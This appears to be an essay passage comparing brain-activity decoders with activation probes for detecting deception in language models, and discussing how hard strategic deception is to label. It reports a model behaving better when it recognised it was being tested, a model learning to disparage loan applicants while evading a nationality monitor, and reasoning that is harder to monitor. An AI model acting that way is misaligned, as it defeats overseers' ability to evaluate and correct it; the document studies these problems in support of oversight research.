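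UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) reports that the decoder's text closely matched the meaning of the original about half the time. When a listener heard a speaker say they didn't have a driver's license yet, the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." When another speaker said they hadn't known whether to scream, cry or run away, the decoder's version began "Started to scream and cry". Both keep the gist, but the second turns something the speaker considered into something that happened. An error like that would matter a great deal if police used the text as evidence.

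Much of this imprecision arises because the BOLD signal is slow, so more than 20 words can affect a single image. Pattern decoding avoids averaging across a whole region, but the signal it uses here still blurs words together in time.

The team also asked people to imagine telling one of five short stories, and could identify the story from the decoder's output. This is good evidence that the method can decode thoughts that aren't responses to a sound or picture. But with only five stories to choose from, a guess would be right a fifth of the time.

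The decoder also needed cooperation. It produced nonsense for people it had not been trained on, and even the participants it was trained on could defeat it by naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Freeman quotes Tang's warning that this requirement could change as the technology improves, but for now it makes the decoder far more suitable for helping someone communicate than for interrogating them.

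### Newer decoders and the problem of private thought

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) decoded scenes instead of speech. The method translates brain activity recorded while a person watches a video into numbers that describe the meaning of a caption. Software then keeps replacing words in a draft caption until its meaning matches those numbers. The method also produced captions for videos that people were only remembering, and it could describe what people were watching without using activity from the brain's main language regions. The software chooses the words in a caption, and the person may never have put the scene into words.

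In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to decode the exact text people typed from brain activity recorded outside the skull. Thirty-five volunteers memorised short sentences and then typed them. With magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, the decoder got an average of 29 per cent of characters wrong, ranging from 18 per cent for the best volunteer to 47 per cent for the worst. With EEG, the average error rate was 65 per cent.

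In *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, Dolan (2026) contrasts this method with brain implants, which can also produce text but require risky surgery. The volunteers were typing, so much of the signal probably came from planning and making finger movements. This makes the result weaker evidence that the method could read a sentence someone was only thinking.

Silent thought is harder to study because researchers cannot label it reliably. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, points out that they cannot match a recording to a person's spontaneous inner monologue. If they tell someone to repeat a word silently, they cannot check whether the person did.

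Jain therefore used silent reading as a substitute, and recorded one participant's EEG as they read about 240,000 words over 49 hours. The correct word appared among the decoder's top ten choices more often than it would by chance, and performance kept improving with more data. Removing the electrodes nearest the visual areas reduced the advantage for individual words by about a third, so some of it probably came from seeing the word. More data may produce a better decoder of reading, but researchers would still need a way to check whether it worked on private thoughts.

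### Whether the brain uses what a decoder reads

Poldrack doubted that researchers' categories match the brain's own, and a classifier trained on labels from those categories has the same problem. Weiskopf, in *What Decoding Can't Do*, further objects that decoding studies often claim functional reverse inference when they have evidence only for predictive reverse inference. Predictive reverse inference treats brain activity as a sign of a mental process, while functional reverse inference takes the activity to be what carries out the process.

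For example, researchers in one study could decode responses to reinforcement, such as rewards, from 30 per cent of all voxels, spread across nearly every major part of the brain. Processing reinforcement is unlikely to be the function of all this tissue. A classifier's weights can also be misleading, because if two voxels carry the same information, the classifier may rely on either one or split the weight between them and predict equally well. A classifier also doesn't distinguish causes from effects, so it would work just as well on activity that the mental process had triggered elsewhere.

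This criticism applies to a conclusion about the 2023 decoder. The team found that it worked much better than chance even when it used only one of three brain regions, and NIH took this to suggest that each region separately represents words and phrases. The result shows that each region carries information about words and phrases, but not that the brain uses that information.

In *Decoding the Brain*, J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein reject the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. A classifier can use any difference in the data, including differences that no other part of the brain responds to. A powerful enough classifier could probably distinguish a face from a house using activity in the retina, but few neuroscientists would say that the retina represents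 faces.

An experiment by Mark Williams and colleagues found that scientists can decode information from a brain area even when the strength of that information has no clear connection with what people do. The researchers could decode an object's category from early visual areas and from a later area that responds to shape. The information was stronger when people identified the object correctly than when they got it wrong, but only in the later area.

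Defenders of decoding reply that most studies use simple linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs much as a neuron might, so another part of the brain could read the same information. This makes it more plausible that the brain uses that information, but doesn't show that it does.

Linking the pattern to behaviour is a better reply, and Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein favour it themselves. Thomas Carlson and colleagues found that people categorised a picture faster when its brain pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary between categories. There would be little reason to expect this if the brain didn't use the information the classifier used. But another feature of the picture, such as its clarity, could affect both the pattern and the speed.

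For prediction alone, it may not matter whether the brain uses the pattern. A paralysed person who wants to communicate needs a decoder that gets the words right, and Weiskopf accepts that decoders can be very good at inferring what someone is doing mentally. But a decoder that relies on a by-product can fail when circumstances change. For example, a lie detector might fail this way if it had learned to recognise an unusual button press.

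### Training a probe to detect deception

An activation probe is much the same kind of classifier, applied to a language model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six open models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights. They had each model write arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as philosophy and nutrition, and labelled the arguments for incorrect answers deceptive.

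They then recorded the activations at the last token of each argument. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. The probe turns one layer's list, a, into a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Here w · a is a weighted sum like the one for the four voxels, and b sets how large the sum must be for the probability of "deceptive" to exceed one half. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

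Probes on the smallest models did no better than chance. Accuracy reached 70 to 80 per cent on models with 7 billion weights or more, and exceeded 90 per cent on a model trained to reason at length. Probes worked best about two-thirds of the way through a model's layers.

Boxo and colleagues also tested whether the information lay in a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of activations. They removed the direction that a probe had used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. One model with 3 billion weights had about 20 usable directions, and two larger models had nearly 100. The models may encode deception in many ways, but arguments for wrong answers probably also differ from arguments for right ones in many respects, such as how often they mention real evidence, and the probes could have used any of these differences.

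As with polygraph screening for spies, even a probe with 90 per cent accuracy would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare.

The models were also told to give incorrect arguments, which Boxo and colleagues acknowledge may not capture true deception. A probe trained this way might learn to detect that a model is arguing for an assigned position rather than deceiving. Cooney and colleagues found that probes did worse on models trained to keep secrets, which suggests that this kind of failure is a real risk.

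### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to build better probes. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, a researcher must know what the model believed and what it was trying to do, which is close to what the probe is supposed to reveal.

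Some misleading behaviour involves no such plan. A stick insect fools predators because of its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the other players will think.

It can be hard to tell which of these a model resembles. In one experiment, developers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. This might have been a plan to evade the monitor or a habit that training had reinforced. Smith and colleagues suspect it was a habit, and recommend testing such cases by changing the circumstances. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical,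 for example, the whining is more likely to be a learned habit.

Role-play also makes labels of deception less certain. MASK, a widely used honesty test, has models play characters who have reasons to lie, such as an agent hiding a security breach from the US president. In that role, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and professional calm, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model's reply may be no more deceptive than an actor's false line on stage.

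A false statement can also be sincere. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first instruction may have changed what the model took to be true, in which case its false answers were mistakes. A researcher who knew that Gemini usually identifies itself correctly could easily have labelled those answers as lies.

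Doubtful labels can hide a probe's failure to detect strategic deception. Suppose a test contains 100 honest answers and 100 answers labelled deceptive, of which 80 are role-play and 20 are strategic deception. A probe that detects all the role-play, none of the strategic deception and raises no false alarms will score 90 per cent. Researchers can't discover the failure from this test unless they can separate the 20 strategic answers from the 80 role-play ones.

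Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, regardless of why it makes them, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could use cases in which the model writes down a plan to deceive. Labelling these cases as deceptive is fairly reliable for current models, but a probe might learn to detect the written plan and miss deception by a model that doesn't write one. Training a model to hold a known belief and then lie about it sounds more promising, but researchers must still check whether the model adopted the belief.

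AI agents may provide better evidence because they act as well as talk. If an agent reports that a file is safe and then works around a fault it found there, its actions contradict its report. People often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions this way, since they can usually guess that it wants food or safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so the same action can fit many combinations of the two.

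Probes trained on simple lies may also detect strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but point out that nobody can test it without good examples of strategic deception. Such probes would also work only if the different kinds of deception have something in common inside the model, and they may not. A chess program can often win by moving one piece out of the way of another's attack, without any internal state that represents this tactic. Each such move may just be the best one its search found. Deception in a language model could similarly be a pattern that people recognise in its behaviour, with no single counterpart in its activations.

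### Changing an activation and running the model again

Researchers can do experiments on a language model that would be impossible on a person. They can record every activation, change some of them, and run the same input again. If they also fix any random choices the software makes, any difference in the answer must come from the change. Neuroscientists can stimulate a patch of brain with magnetic pulses or electrodes, but they can't set each neuron to a chosen value or return a person to the same moment with no memory of the first attempt.

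This gives a direct answer to the question Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein asked about brains. If changing a pattern changes what the model does, the model uses something in that pattern. One common method is to average a model's activations over prompts of one kind, subtract the average over prompts of another kind, and use the difference as a direction, v:

new activation = old activation − k × v

The number k sets the size of the change.

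*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used such a direction on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model was very good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The original score of zero was therefore partly a measure of how well the model recognised tests.

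The experiment is strong evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that it specifically represents recognising a test. If the direction also represents general caution, subtracting it would make the model less careful everywhere, and the 8 per cent figure would overstate the rate outside tests. Researchers can check for this by subtracting random directions of the same size and by measuring caution on ordinary tasks. Similar experiments could help AISI and Anthropic determine why newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5.

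### Monitoring models from the inside

Probes need labels for every property they detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no such labels. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activation.

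Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions to find cases where the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested without saying so. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Like the text from the 2023 brain decoder, a description can be fluent but include details the activation doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

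Anthropic now puts more effort into tools of this kind. Its interpretability team once aimed mainly at a full account of how models work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A Google DeepMind team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by translating activations into text, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

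AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits. One difficulty with deception probes is that nobody can yet calculate a trustworthy Bayes factor for an alarm. Researchers would need to know how often the probe responds to strategic deception, and they have few examples they can confidently label. A full record of activations preserves differences between thoughts that a power reading averages away. Researchers must still decide whether a role-played lie counts as deception, and find out whether a probe trained on such lies would detect one that a model told for its own reasons.
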